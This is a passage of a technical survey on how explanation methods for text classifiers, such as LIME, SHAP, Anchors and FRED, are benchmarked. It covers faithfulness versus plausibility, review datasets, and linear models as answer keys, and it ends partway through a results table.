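# Benchmarks for text explanation methods: datasets, models and validity for modern language models

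## What is tested when an explanation of a text model is tested

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as spam or not spam, or favourable or unfavourable for a review. Most classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples, and the result is a large set of numbers rather than rules written by a person. An explanation method reports what a particular output of such a model depended on. A doctor or a loan officer might use the report to decide whether to trust the output, and an engineer might use it to find a fault in the model. These uses depend on the report being right, which benchmarks for explanation methods are meant to check.

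### One review, three explanations

*Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) uses the restaurant review "poor drinks, decent food, great service" as an example. A sentiment classifier, which sorts reviews into positive and negative, labels it positive. An explanation of that label can take several forms.

An attribution gives each word or token of the input an importance score. A token is the unit of text that most language models process, either a word or part of one. Here the attribution might, for example, assign +2.0 to "great", +0.5 to "decent", −1.5 to "poor" and zero to the three nouns. Software usually displays the scores as a heat map, with one colour for words that pushed towards the label and another for words that pushed against it.

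A rationale is a subset of the input's words, such as "decent" and "great" or just "great", offered as the reason for the output without scores. Which subset counts as the reason depends on the criterion used. FRED, a method from Lopardo and his co-authors, searches for the smallest set of words whose removal lowers the model's confidence by a chosen amount. Other methods search for the smallest set whose presence is enough to keep the label, and the two sets can differ.

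A written explanation consists of ordinary sentences, usually from the language model itself, such as "The reviewer disliked the drinks but found the food acceptable and praised the service, so the review is positive on balance." It can contain things that the input does not, such as the judgement that good service outweighs bad drinks. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that this freedom rules out one kind of test. A researcher can delete highlighted words from a review and see what the model does, but cannot do this with a written explanation, because it was never part of the input.

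### From words to a label

The simplest text models represent a text as a bag of words, which records how often each word occurs but not the order. "Great drinks, decent food, poor service" has the same bag of words as the original review, although it expresses a different opinion. A linear classifier adds up one fixed weight per word and compares the sum with a threshold. If the illustrative scores above are its weights and the threshold is zero, the review's sum is 2.0 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1.0, so the label is positive. For this model, the attribution consists of the same numbers the model adds up to make its prediction.

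In practice the classifier seldom works on raw counts, because words like "the" would swamp everything else. The usual correction is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, which gives a word a high value if it is frequent in the document and rare in the collection. One common version, which Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out, multiplies the number of times the word occurs in the document by

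ln((N + 1) / (n + 1)) + 1,

where N is the number of documents in the collection and n the number that contain the word. (They then rescale each document's values to a common length.) Take a collection of 1,000 reviews. A word that appears in all of them gets a factor of 1, "great" in 200 of them gets about 2.6, and "drinks" in 20 of them gets about 4.9. The linear classifier then multiplies each word's TF-IDF value by that word's weight, adds the products, and compares the total with the threshold as before.

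A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, has no such list of weights to copy out. It represents each token as a vector (a row of numbers), keeps track of token order, and recomputes every vector at each layer, using self-attention to mix in information from other tokens. After a few layers the vector at "poor" also carries information about "drinks", and the same word can push the output one way in "poor drinks" and another in "far from poor". *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes encoder-only transformers such as BERT, which use the context on both sides of a token and suit classification, from decoder-only ones such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, which produce text one token at a time, each conditioned on those before it. A third group combines an encoder with a decoder.

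### How attribution methods get their scores

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which has become one of the most popular explanation methods. LIME queries the model many times but needs no access to its internals. It fits a linear model that approximates the original model near a single text.

LIME first makes copies of the text with words deleted, 5,000 by default. For each copy, it draws a random number between one and the number of distinct words, picks that many words at random, and deletes every occurrence of them. One copy of the restaurant review might read "poor drinks, decent food, service" and another "drinks great". LIME then runs the model on each copy and records the probability of the label. If the linear classifier above turns its sum into a probability with the standard logistic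 function, the full review gets 0.73. Deleting "great" lowers the probability to 0.27, and deleting "poor" raises it to 0.92.

LIME weights each copy by its closeness to the original text, because a copy that has lost most of its words provides little information about the original. In the default version that Mardaoui and Garreau analyse, the weight is exp(−d²/2ν²), where d is one minus the square root of the share of distinct words that remain, and ν, the bandwidth, is 0.25. For a text of six different words, a copy with one word missing gets a weight of 0.94, a copy with three missing gets 0.50, and a copy with five missing gets 0.06.

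LIME next fits the imitation, called a surrogate. This is a linear model that predicts the probability the real model returned, using ones and zeros that mark each word as present or absent. LIME fits it by ridge regression, which minimizes the weighted squared errors plus a slight penalty on large coefficients. The user sees all the coefficients or only the largest few. The coefficient of "great" is roughly how much the word's presence adds to the probability of a positive label, among variants of this one review.

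The recipe itself has two weak points. First, a sum of separate word effects cannot express a meaning that "not" and "bad" have only in combination, and Ribeiro and his co-authors accept that no faithful linear explanation may exist where a model is highly non-linear even close to the text. Second, Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, although it can reverse a word's apparent effect. In one of their examples, the word "came" counts against the label at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2.

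*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which scores words using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP reveals the words of the review one at a time and records how much each one changes the model's expected output. A word's score is its average change over every possible order of the words (720 orders for six words). The scores plus the output expected before any word is known equal the model's actual output exactly, which LIME's coefficients do not guarantee. However, the number of word combinations doubles with every extra word, so practical versions have to estimate the scores.

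Gradient methods do need access to the model's internals. The gradient measures how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in a word's vector, and *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) was an early paper that used its size to measure a word's importance. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, object that this measures sensitivity rather than contribution. To estimate contribution, other methods multiply the gradient by the word's vector, or average gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one (integrated gradients).

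Attention weights are the proportions in which a model mixes its token vectors. Because the model already produces one weight per token, researchers have often read the weights as importance scores. Bastings and Filippova see no good reason to do so, because the weights describe a single point in the computation, where each vector may already hold information from other words. Jain and Wallace also found in 2019 that very different weights can often yield the same prediction.

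Anchors returns a rationale instead of scores. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) describes the default version, which looks for the shortest set of words that preserves the label in at least 95% of random variants of the text. Each variant keeps the words in the set and replaces every other word with a placeholder with probability one half. For a review that called the menu great, the service not bad and the prices fine, the anchor was "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", which kept the positive label 97% of the time.

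LIME and Anchors can return different words for the same model even when both work correctly. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) applies them to a classifier that outputs "positive" if a review contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". On a review with all three words, LIME gives weight to all three. Anchors returns only "good", as it also does for a classifier that checks only for "good". LIME measures what each word adds on average across copies of the review with words removed, whereas Anchors looks for words that are enough to secure the label. If a test marks one of these answers wrong, its designers have decided, perhaps without noticing, which question an explanation ought to answer.

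### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the source of the standard vocabulary for judging explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, and an explanation can have either property without the other.

In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It classified 94% of the held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation for one post listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message header that have nothing to do with religion. The training data supports this explanation, since "Posting" occurs in 22% of the examples and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. If a second method had highlighted "God", "belief" and "scripture"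 in the same post, most readers would prefer its explanation. But that explanation would have hidden the classifier's reliance on header words, which an engineer needs to know about.

Asking people which explanation is better therefore measures plausibility. Even a useful explanation can misrepresent what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon get better at telling good outputs from bad ones, even though the highlighting would not reflect how the model reached them. They also describe a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. An unfaithful explanation is worse in this situation if it is convincing.

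Generative language models make the problem worse because they are best at producing fluent, sensible prose. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), a study of explanations across languages, cites earlier findings that these models' explanations of their own answers can be persuasive but unfaithful. For example, the sentence about drinks and service quoted earlier would read just as well if the model had labelled the review positive only because of the word "great".

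Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic can always find an input on which a given method fails. They want a graded measure that could show, for example, that a method is faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

### The missing answer key and the four parts of a test

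The main difficulty in testing explanations is that nobody has a list of a neural model's true reasons. Engineers with access to the model can read every number in it, but no agreed procedure translates those numbers into how much each word mattered. Sun notes that researchers therefore assess faithfulness in language models through proxies, each with its own assumptions, and that the results can change with the task and the model. Lopardo and colleagues, whose paper supplied the restaurant review, acknowledge that there is "no perfect way to verify explanation correctness". Human judgement cannot solve the problem either because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, people who understood the model well enough to mark its explanations would not need them.

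Every test of an explanation method works around this difficulty, and it has four parts: the texts, the model, an answer key or a substitute for one, and a score. The texts and the model together are the testbed. In the LIME paper's test of faithfulness, for instance, the texts are product reviews, the models are classifiers restricted to at most ten words per review, the key is those words, and the score is the share of them that the explanation recovers. No key exists for RoBERTa, a transformer, so Lopardo et al. use the model's behaviour instead, measuring how its confidence changes when they remove the words of the explanation or keep only those words.

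The choice of model largely determines what kind of answer key is available. A linear classifier comes with one, but it also needs explaining least. For a transformer, a researcher can plant a cue in the training data so that at least one reason is known in advance, fall back on the model's behaviour, or test whether a person who has read the explanation can predict what the model will do next. People can also mark the words that justify a label, as in the hate-speech benchmark HateXplain. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, correctly classifies that benchmark under plausibility, since the marks record why a person would choose the label. On the newsgroup messages, the explanation that exposed the header words would have failed if checked against such a key.

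The length of a text affects how easily a method can succeed by chance. Suppose the key for the six-word restaurant review is the word "great" and a method may select two words. Two random picks would include "great" one time in three. IMDb film reviews average about 230 words, and in a review of that length where "great" occurs once, two random picks would include it less than one time in a hundred. A success rate of 40% would be barely better than chance on the first text and far better on the second, so a score needs a random baseline, the result of picking or ranking words at random on the same texts.

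## Why review datasets became the standard texts

The first tests of LIME, in 2016, used two sets of 2,000 Amazon reviews, one of books and one of DVDs, which classifiers labelled as positive or negative. Most later tests of explanation methods have also used reviews, taken from a few public datasets.

| Dataset | Size | Average length in words | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | about 1,000 | 10 | a "liked" or "not liked" mark |
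| SST-2 (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | 9,613 sentences from film reviews | 17 | paid readers, on a five-point scale |
| Yelp polarity | 598,000 | 154 | star ratings |
| IMDb | 50,000 film reviews | about 240 | star ratings |
| Film reviews with marked rationales | 2,000 | about 770 | the critics' own ratings |

The figures for SST-2 and Yelp come from *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022). SST-2 leaves out sentences that readers rated neutral. A second version of SST-2 has about 67,000 training items because it counts sentence fragments separately. Two papers that report results "on SST-2" may therefore have used different texts.

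In 2007 Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko asked annotators to mark the passages in the last set that justified each label. ERASER, a 2020 benchmark built from datasets with human rationales, included these reviews.

### The attractions of a review

Reviews come with star ratings that serve as labels, so a researcher can collect half a million examples without paying an annotator. These labels are crude, however. Yelp polarity counts one and two stars as negative and three and four as positive, so a lukewarm three-star review gets the same label as an enthusiastic one. The labels can also be unbalanced. In the Amazon digital-music reviews that Chrysostomou and Aletras use, 94% of the training examples are positive, so a program that called every review positive would be right on 94% of them.

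Readers also need no training to judge whether "superb" in a review should count towards a favourable verdict, whereas judging the highlighted words in a radiology report takes a radiologist. The film reviews have rationales partly because ordinary readers could supply them.

The range of lengths is useful because methods behave differently on short and long texts. Lopardo and colleagues found that Anchors did well on the restaurant reviews but became erratic on longer documents. SHAP's explanations of short reviews hardly varied between runs, which they attribute to SHAP being able to try every combination of words. Reviews also let researchers change the subject while keeping the task the same. Chrysostomou and Aletras moved from sentences about films to full film reviews to restaurant reviews, and the task each time was to label the text positive or negative.

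Finally, earlier papers used these datasets, so a new method needs scores on them to be compared with the old ones. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement*, reused all six of Chrysostomou and Aletras's review datasets. They print figures that match the earlier paper's in brackets beside their own scores. Both papers average the effect of removing several shares of the text, but the comparison is inexact because the earlier paper uses 2, 10, 20 and 50% and the later one uses 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50%.

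### A habit that outlived its models

Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) describe *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* in their title as a method for "explaining large language models". They tested it on BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT, using SST-2, IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes (another set of film reviews), plus one question-answering dataset. Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues (2025) also use "LLMs" in the title of *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI*, and they tested five BERT-type encoders. This usage was common when BERT was among the largest models available, but most readers now take "large language model" to mean a system that generates text.

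Other researchers have switched to generative models but still use review datasets. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) used Llama and Mistral models with datasets from an earlier paper. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) applies its method to Llama on IMDb. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, on SST-2. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) includes a chapter on explaining BERT's labels for Yelp reviews.

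| Work | Date | Model explained | Reviews | Other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha Roy and Kundu | December 2024 | BERT, DistilBERT | SST-2, IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes | question answering |
| Mersha and colleagues | March 2025 | five encoders, TinyBERT to DeBERTa-xlarge | IMDb | tweets |
| Huang and Chan | January 2026 | Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B | IMDb, SST-2 | yes/no questions, two text-generation sets |
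| *Layer-wise Target Propagation* | March 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | IMDb | a sentence-completion task |
| *Beyond Surface Alignment* (one chapter) | August 2026 | BERT | Yelp polarity | |
| Xie and Al-Moubayed | October 2026 | GPT-2 Small | SST-2 | |

These six papers show that a recent date or a title about language models is a poor guide to how demanding the texts were. They are only examples, so we can't use them to estimate what share of the field still relies on reviews.

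### How far word counts go

A bag-of-words model cannot use word order, so its accuracy on a dataset is one indication of what the dataset demands. Maas and colleagues reported about 88% accuracy for a linear bag-of-words classifier on IMDb, which they released in 2011. Socher and colleagues reported about 82% for a simple word-counting classifier on the two-way task in SST, which they released in 2013.

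Fine-tuned transformers do better than word counts, especially on short texts. Chrysostomou and Aletras's BERT reached F1 scores of 91.1 on IMDb and 90.1 on SST (F1 is close to accuracy when the classes are balanced, as they are here). RoBERTa reached 95.0% on IMDb in Lopardo and colleagues' tests, and 94.2% on SST-2 in *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (Sun, Oikarinen and Weng, 2024). The transformers gain three to seven points over word counts on IMDb. They gain eight to twelve on SST, which removes roughly half to two thirds of the errors. A 240-word review usually repeats its opinion, while a 17-word sentence may contain one opinion word and a "not" that reverses it.

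Generative models have not widened the gap much. In *Poodle* (2025), a large language model labelled 93.7% of IMDb test reviews correctly, about as well as the fine-tuned encoders, though the reviews may have been in its training data. The closest comparison with current models, *NEPSEE* (2026), uses Nepali text and reports an F1 of 0.766 for the best word-count model, 0.877 for the best fine-tuned encoder, and 0.882 to 0.896 for three commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5.

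Some results suggest that counting words is not enough to classify reviews, but the evidence is weak. Lopardo and colleagues' logistic regression, trained with a software library's default settings, scored only 71.0% on IMDb, 24 points behind RoBERTa. Maas and colleagues had reached 88% with the same kind of model, so most of that gap reflects the weak baseline. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether SST-2 is too simple for an attribution method to gain anything from being sensitive to combinations of words. Their bag-of-words model scored 62.9% and a classifier using GPT-2's internal features scored 76.1%, so they concluded that the features do more than spot sentiment words. But both scores are lower than word counting achieved on SST in 2013, though possibly on a different version of the data, so the result is poor evidence that classifying SST-2 requires word order.

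Most labels, including nearly nine in ten on IMDb, can therefore be predicted without word order. A transformer may still use word order when it processes a review, but a model that ignores it loses little accuracy on these datasets, and testing on them seldom reveals that an explanation method cannot represent it. For example, a method that scores each word in isolation can be wrong about every "not bad" in the collection and still get a good average score.

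### Many cues for one label

Chrysostomou and Aletras also tested a classifier whose first part selects words from the review and whose second part predicts the label from those words alone. On IMDb, the first part selected 1.9% of the text, about five words per review, and the classifier scored 82.0, against 87.4 for a similar model that used the full text. Five words are therefore usually enough to predict the label, although the first part processes the whole review and may use context to choose them. On SST, the first part selected 57% of the sentence, and the classifier came within about four points of the full-text model.

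This makes long reviews hard to use for testing explanation methods. Suppose a critic calls a film "superb", "moving" and "unforgettable". A model may rely on all three words and still be almost as confident when one of them is removed. If three methods each named a different word, all three could be right, but each would look wrong because deleting its word would barely change the model's confidence. Consistent with this, when Lopardo and colleagues masked the words that LIME ranked highest, RoBERTa's confidence fell by 0.53 on restaurant reviews but by only 0.22 on IMDb. Part of the difference may be because they masked a smaller share of the longer IMDb texts (4%, against 13% for the restaurant reviews).

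The same cues also recur from one review to the next, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* takes advantage of this. Sampling-based SHAP took about three minutes per Yelp review, and its scores changed noticeably with the random seed, so the paper proposes training a second model to predict the scores directly. This is feasible because emotional words matter in so many reviews. For a benchmark, however, the recurrence is a weakness. A program that highlighted every word on a fixed list of emotional terms, without consulting the classifier, would produce convincing heat maps. It would also score well on faithfulness whenever the classifier relied on those terms. When the plausible words are also the ones the classifier uses, a test cannot show whether a method has identified what the classifier relies on or only what looks plausible.

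Using several review datasets does not solve this, because they share a vocabulary. Good results on IMDb, SST-2 and Yelp are therefore closer to one result than to three independent ones. In Chrysostomou and Aletras's experiments, BERT fine-tuned only on IMDb scored 91.0 on Yelp restaurant reviews, against 96.9 for BERT fine-tuned on Yelp.

### Negation, sarcasm and doubtful labels

The datasets do contain harder cases, but they are scattered and unmarked. Huang and Chan show a long negative IMDb review whose sentiment depends on the phrase "very little positive". Their method, Grad-ELLM, highlights the whole phrase, while others tend to pick out "positive" or a neighbouring word. The example shows what a single-word explanation can miss, but it is weak evidence for Grad-ELLM because Huang and Chan chose it and it shows only plausibility.

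Sarcasm is harder still to use in a test. If a heat map marks "great" as negative in "a great way to waste two hours", the model may have detected the sarcasm, or the explanation method may have made an error. IMDb does not label sarcastic reviews, so researchers cannot easily collect them and score them separately.

Some labels are open to dispute. *ZeroTuning* (2025) quotes an SST-2 sentence, labelled positive, that begins "hardly a masterpiece" and goes on to praise the film's good cause and interesting people. A language model classified it as negative and gave a sensible reason. After an adjustment to its attention, the model classified it as positive and gave another sensible reason. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in 2021 that about 2.9% of IMDb's test labels, or some 725 of 25,000, are outright errors. These could account for nearly half the apparent mistakes of a model with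 94% accuracy. Label errors do less harm to tests of faithfulness, which concern why the model gave its output, whether or not the output was correct. They matter more when a test compares explanations with human rationales, since the annotators marked passages to support the official label.

### Rewriting reviews to break single-word cues

In 2020 two groups tried to fix weaknesses in IMDb by editing its reviews. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of about 2,400 reviews with as few changes as possible. A linear classifier trained on the original reviews scored 80% on other originals and 51% on the rewritten ones, no better than guessing. BERT lost only about five points. Gardner and colleagues, in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had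 researchers make similar edits to 488 test reviews, and BERT's accuracy fell from about 94% to 84%. Word counts that are enough to classify ordinary reviews therefore fail on pairs that share most of their words but have different labels.

The pairs also allow a check on explanations that natural reviews do not. If a model changes its label between the original and the rewrite, the cause must lie in the edited words, perhaps in combination with the rest. An explanation that gives those words no importance in either version has missed at least part of that cause. The check does not cover everything the model relied on, because people edit the words they think carry the opinion. If a classifier has learned to mark down any review containing "horror", that word will probably remain in the rewrite, and the pair will not reveal that the classifier relies on it.

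Xie and Al-Moubayed applied this idea on a smaller scale to SST-2. They deleted the only sentiment word from some sentences and added an opinion clause to neutral ones. They then tested whether attribution methods could identify which of GPT-2's internal features had changed. SHAP scored 0.79 for additions and 0.52 for deletions, where 0.5 is chance. A method may therefore be good at finding a cue that is present but fail to detect the loss of one, and unedited reviews would not have revealed this difference.

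### What readable texts make visible

The strongest argument for reviews is that gross failures on them are easy to see. If a heat map for a film review highlights "the" and a stray formatting code, either the classifier or the explanation method has gone wrong. Because the task is easy, it also provides a check on the model. Lopardo and colleagues included a DistilBERT that they had not trained for sentiment, and it scored 50.0% on the restaurant reviews and on IMDb. Word counts reach 80% or more on this task, so the model clearly had not learned to classify sentiment, and there was nothing to explain. On an obscure legal task, the same score might have been blamed on the difficulty of the problem.

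Failing an easy test is also more informative than failing a hard one. Huang and Chan blanked out words at random, with higher odds for words a method had rated important, and measured how far the output shifted. They held the expected amount of removed text constant. On SST-2, randomly assigned scores beat all eight attribution methods for one of their two language models. For the other, only Grad-ELLM beat random scores, by 0.315 to 0.312. All eight did beat random scores on the companion measure, which tends to keep the highly rated words, so the first measure may be partly responsible for the poor results.

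## Linear classifiers as models whose answers are known

A linear classifier computes its output by adding up one number per word, so researchers can score an explanation against those numbers rather than against the words a reader would have highlighted. They can therefore tell which of several sensible heat maps of a film review is right, whereas a reader can only rule out the absurd ones.

The number for each word is its contribution, which is the word's weight times its value in the text. Suppose a classifier has a weight of 1.2 for "superb" and −0.9 for "slow", and the two words have TF-IDF values of 0.5 and 0.6 in a review. "Superb" then contributes 0.60 and "slow" contributes −0.54. A word that does not occur in the review contributes nothing, however large its weight.

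Many linear text classifiers are logistic regressions, which convert the sum into a probability p. The contributions add up exactly only on the scale of log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …,

where w₀ is a constant, each x is a word's value and each w its weight. On the probability scale, the same contribution can look large or tiny. In the restaurant review, deleting "great" (a contribution of 2.0) took the probability from 0.73 to 0.27. If the sum had been 6.0 instead of 1.0, the same deletion would have taken it only from 0.998 to 0.982. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, therefore had each method explain the log-odds. They also used naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the features as independent within each class, because its log-odds split into one term per feature in the same way.

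### LIME's test of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues used this kind of answer key on their book and DVD reviews, with 1,600 reviews of each type for training and 400 for testing. They trained a sparse logistic regression, in which most words have a weight of zero, and a decision tree, which classifies a review by checking whether particular words are present, one after another. The key for each review was the set of words the classifier used, at most ten, and the score was recall, the share of those words that an explanation included.

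The experiment compared LIME with three other methods, and all four could return up to ten words. The first picked words at random. The second, a greedy method, repeatedly deleted the word that contributed most to the predicted class, until the label changed or it had deleted ten words. The third, called Parzen, approximated the classifier over the whole dataset with a smooth function and took the words with the steepest gradients.

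LIME recovered more than 90% of the key words on average, for both classifiers and both sets of reviews. Parzen's recall was low, probably because it is hard to approximate a classifier globally when there are thousands of possible words. The greedy method did about as well as Parzen on logistic regression and much worse on trees.

A small tree that Mardaoui and Garreau analyse shows why. It outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". In a review with all three words, deleting any one of them leaves the output at 1, because either "food" or the other two words remain. The greedy method therefore finds no effect for any single word and has no basis for its first choice. LIME deletes many words at once, so some of its copies of the review lack both "food" and "about", and the output for those copies is 0. For a long review and a very wide bandwidth,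 Mardaoui and Garreau's formula gives LIME coefficients of about 0.7 for "food", 0.2 for each of the other two words, and almost zero for the rest.

Recall of 90% is far above chance, since ten words picked at random from a review with 100 different words would recover 10% of the key on average. But recall doesn't penalise irrelevant words. If the classifier used only three words of a review, a ten-word explanation could include seven irrelevant ones and still score 100%. Recall also doesn't measure whether the signs and sizes of the weights are right, so an explanation that counted "terrible" in favour of a positive label would lose no points. The logistic regression also suited LIME unusually well, because LIME's surrogate is itself a linear model of which words are present.

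### What LIME's coefficients converge to

Mardaoui and Garreau address the signs and sizes mathematically. They show that for a linear model on TF-IDF values, LIME's coefficient for a word is approximately

1.36 × the word's weight × the word's TF-IDF value.

The proof starts from a model in which only one word has a non-zero weight. LIME's explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of its explanations of each, so the result extends to any linear model. In the example above, LIME would give "superb" about 0.82 and "slow" about −0.73. The constant is the same for every word, so signs, ranking and proportions all survive. (It assumes that no word makes up much of the document's TF-IDF vector. Values of 0.5 and 0.6 strain that assumption, so these two figures only illustrate the arithmetic.)

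The constant would be 1 if this version of TF-IDF did not rescale each document to a fixed length. Because of the rescaling, when LIME deletes some words, the values of the remaining ones rise by about 22% on average, which inflates their apparent effect.

Mardaoui and Garreau derive the formula for an infinite bandwidth, which gives every copy of the text the same weight, no matter how many words were deleted. In their experiments, the formula also fitted well at the default bandwidth of 0.25, but at 0.05 it overestimated the size of the coefficients. With the default 5,000 copies, repeated runs on a Yelp review of 29 different words gave coefficients clustered around the predicted values, but with 50 copies the explanations varied greatly.

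Their formal guarantee is much weaker than these experiments suggest. The number of copies it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of different words. For that Yelp review at the default bandwidth, it exceeds 10⁸⁰. They suspect that the bound is too pessimistic, and they saw no problems with a longer document. They also could not prove that LIME for text gives exactly zero weight to words the model ignores. The analysis leaves out the step in which LIME selects a few words to show, which Ribeiro and his co-authors relied on in 2016.

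### Disputes about the key

Even for a linear model, people can disagree about the right answer. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, object that some of a linear model's weights serve to cancel noise. Their abstract example can be adapted to text. Suppose long reviews contain "good" more often whatever their verdict, so that the value of "good" reflects the opinion plus a length effect, while the value of "the" reflects the length effect alone. The best classifier then gives "good" a weight of 1 and "the" a weight of −1 to cancel the length effect. For an opinion of 0.5 and a length effect of 2.0, the values are 2.5 and 2.0 and the output is 0.5.

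Multiplying weights by values gives "good" +2.5 and "the" −2.0. Kindermans and his co-authors would give them 0.5 and 0, because only "good" carries information about the opinion. Both pairs of scores add up to the output of 0.5. The first correctly describes what the classifier relied on, since deleting "the" would raise the output to 2.5. The second describes what in the data indicates the opinion. *Learning Explanations from Language Data* (Harbecke, Schwarzenberg and Alt, 2018) applied one of the resulting methods, PatternAttribution, to text and found its explanations meaningful, though with room for improvement.

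The choice of reference point causes a similar problem. Rahnama and colleagues used 20 datasets to compare LIME, SHAP and a permutation method that swaps in a feature's values from other examples. On some datasets, the rank correlation between the true contributions and the scores from LIME or SHAP was small or negative. Rahnama's later summary in *Evaluating Local Explanations with MIAS* reports that LIME and a common version of SHAP were faithful to linear regression but not to logistic regression or naive Bayes.

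Part of this may arise because the method and the key use different baselines. If a medical model has a weight of 0.1 for age and the patient is 50, the key gives age a contribution of 5.0, measured from an age of zero. SHAP usually measures from the average patient, so if the average age is also 50, it gives age a score of 0. Both scores are correct for their baselines. This explanation fits the finding that rescaling the data greatly changed the measured accuracy, especially for logistic regression. The problem is smaller for a bag of words, because most words are absent from most texts and their average values are therefore close to zero. Deleting a word also sets its value to exactly zero, which is the key's baseline.

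The best method also depended on the measure of agreement. The permutation method did best on rank correlation, while LIME did best on two measures that compare the scores themselves. Rank correlation can penalize a method for misordering unimportant features, and a review scored by a linear classifier may contain dozens of words with almost no effect on the output.

### "Not good"

In a linear classifier, a word contributes the same amount whatever words surround it, so a test on such a classifier cannot show whether an explanation method can handle interactions between words. A model with an interaction might score an empty text and "not" alone as 0, "good" alone as 1, and "not good" as −1, so that "not" has no effect by itself but reverses the score of "good".

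LIME would approximate this model with a constant plus one coefficient per word. If all four texts have equal weight, the least-squares solution is a constant of 0.5, a coefficient of 0 for "good" and a coefficient of −1 for "not".

| Text | Model's score | Score from the additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0.5 |
| good | 1 | 0.5 |
| not | 0 | −0.5 |
| not good | −1 | −0.5 |

The fit is off by 0.5 on every text. Shapley values are computed differently but give the two words the same scores. Adding "good" to an empty text raises the score by 1, and adding it after "not" lowers the score by 1, so its average effect is 0. Adding "not" to an empty text changes nothing, and adding it after "good" lowers the score by 2, so its average effect is −1.

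A user who saw these scores would wrongly conclude that "good" was irrelevant and that "not" was a negative word. A linear classifier with weights of 0 for "good" and −1 for "not" would produce the same explanation, so the user could not tell the two models apart from the explanation, even though the linear classifier would score "not" alone as −1 and "good" alone as 0.

More copies of the text or a better bandwidth would not help. Lundberg and Lee define additive attribution methods, which include LIME and SHAP, as those whose explanation is a constant plus one term for each feature present, so there is no term for a pair of words. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) points out that no single additive explanation can fully describe a model with non-additive parts. Methods differ in how they compress the interaction into single-feature terms, and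 each result can be correct by its method's definition.

*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) tested five methods, including LIME and SHAP, on thousands of synthetic models. Each model was a sum of terms, some of which combined several features, so the true contribution of each term could be calculated from the formula. The error of all five methods grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP was the most accurate, and LIME failed to produce explanations for a substantial share of the models. The study did not test text classifiers, but words can interact in far more ways in a transformer processing a 200-word review than in the phrase "not good".

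### From linear proofs to neural tables

Lopardo and colleagues published FRED in 2023 and revised it in 2024, with a proof for simple models and experiments on neural ones. FRED returns a set of words whose removal must lower the model's average output by a threshold, which is 15% by default. For a linear model, they prove that this set never includes a word with a negative weight. FRED adds words in order of weight times rarity (the part of TF-IDF that depends on the whole collection) until it reaches the threshold.

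This ranking can differ from LIME's even though both methods work correctly. Suppose "good" occurs twice and contributes 0.4 each time, while "superb" occurs once and contributes 0.6. LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, so it ranks "good" first, with a total of 0.8. FRED counts each occurrence separately, so it ranks "superb" first.

A second proposition concerns a model that outputs 1 only if several particular words are all present. FRED returns only the word that occurs least often, because removing it changes the output with the fewest deletions. LIME would give weight to all of the words, so an answer key that listed them all would favour LIME.

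For neural models, the paper measures how far confidence falls when a placeholder replaces the words of the explanation. Each test used 100 reviews that the model had labelled positive. These are the results for IMDb:

| Method | DistilBERT: words masked | DistilBERT: fall in confidence | RoBERTa: words masked | RoBERTa: fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRED | 38.7% | 0.020 | 6.9% | 0.249 |
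| LIME | 29.2% | 0.019 | 3.8% | 0.219 |
| SHAP | 38.1% | 0.016 | 3.8% | 0.149 |

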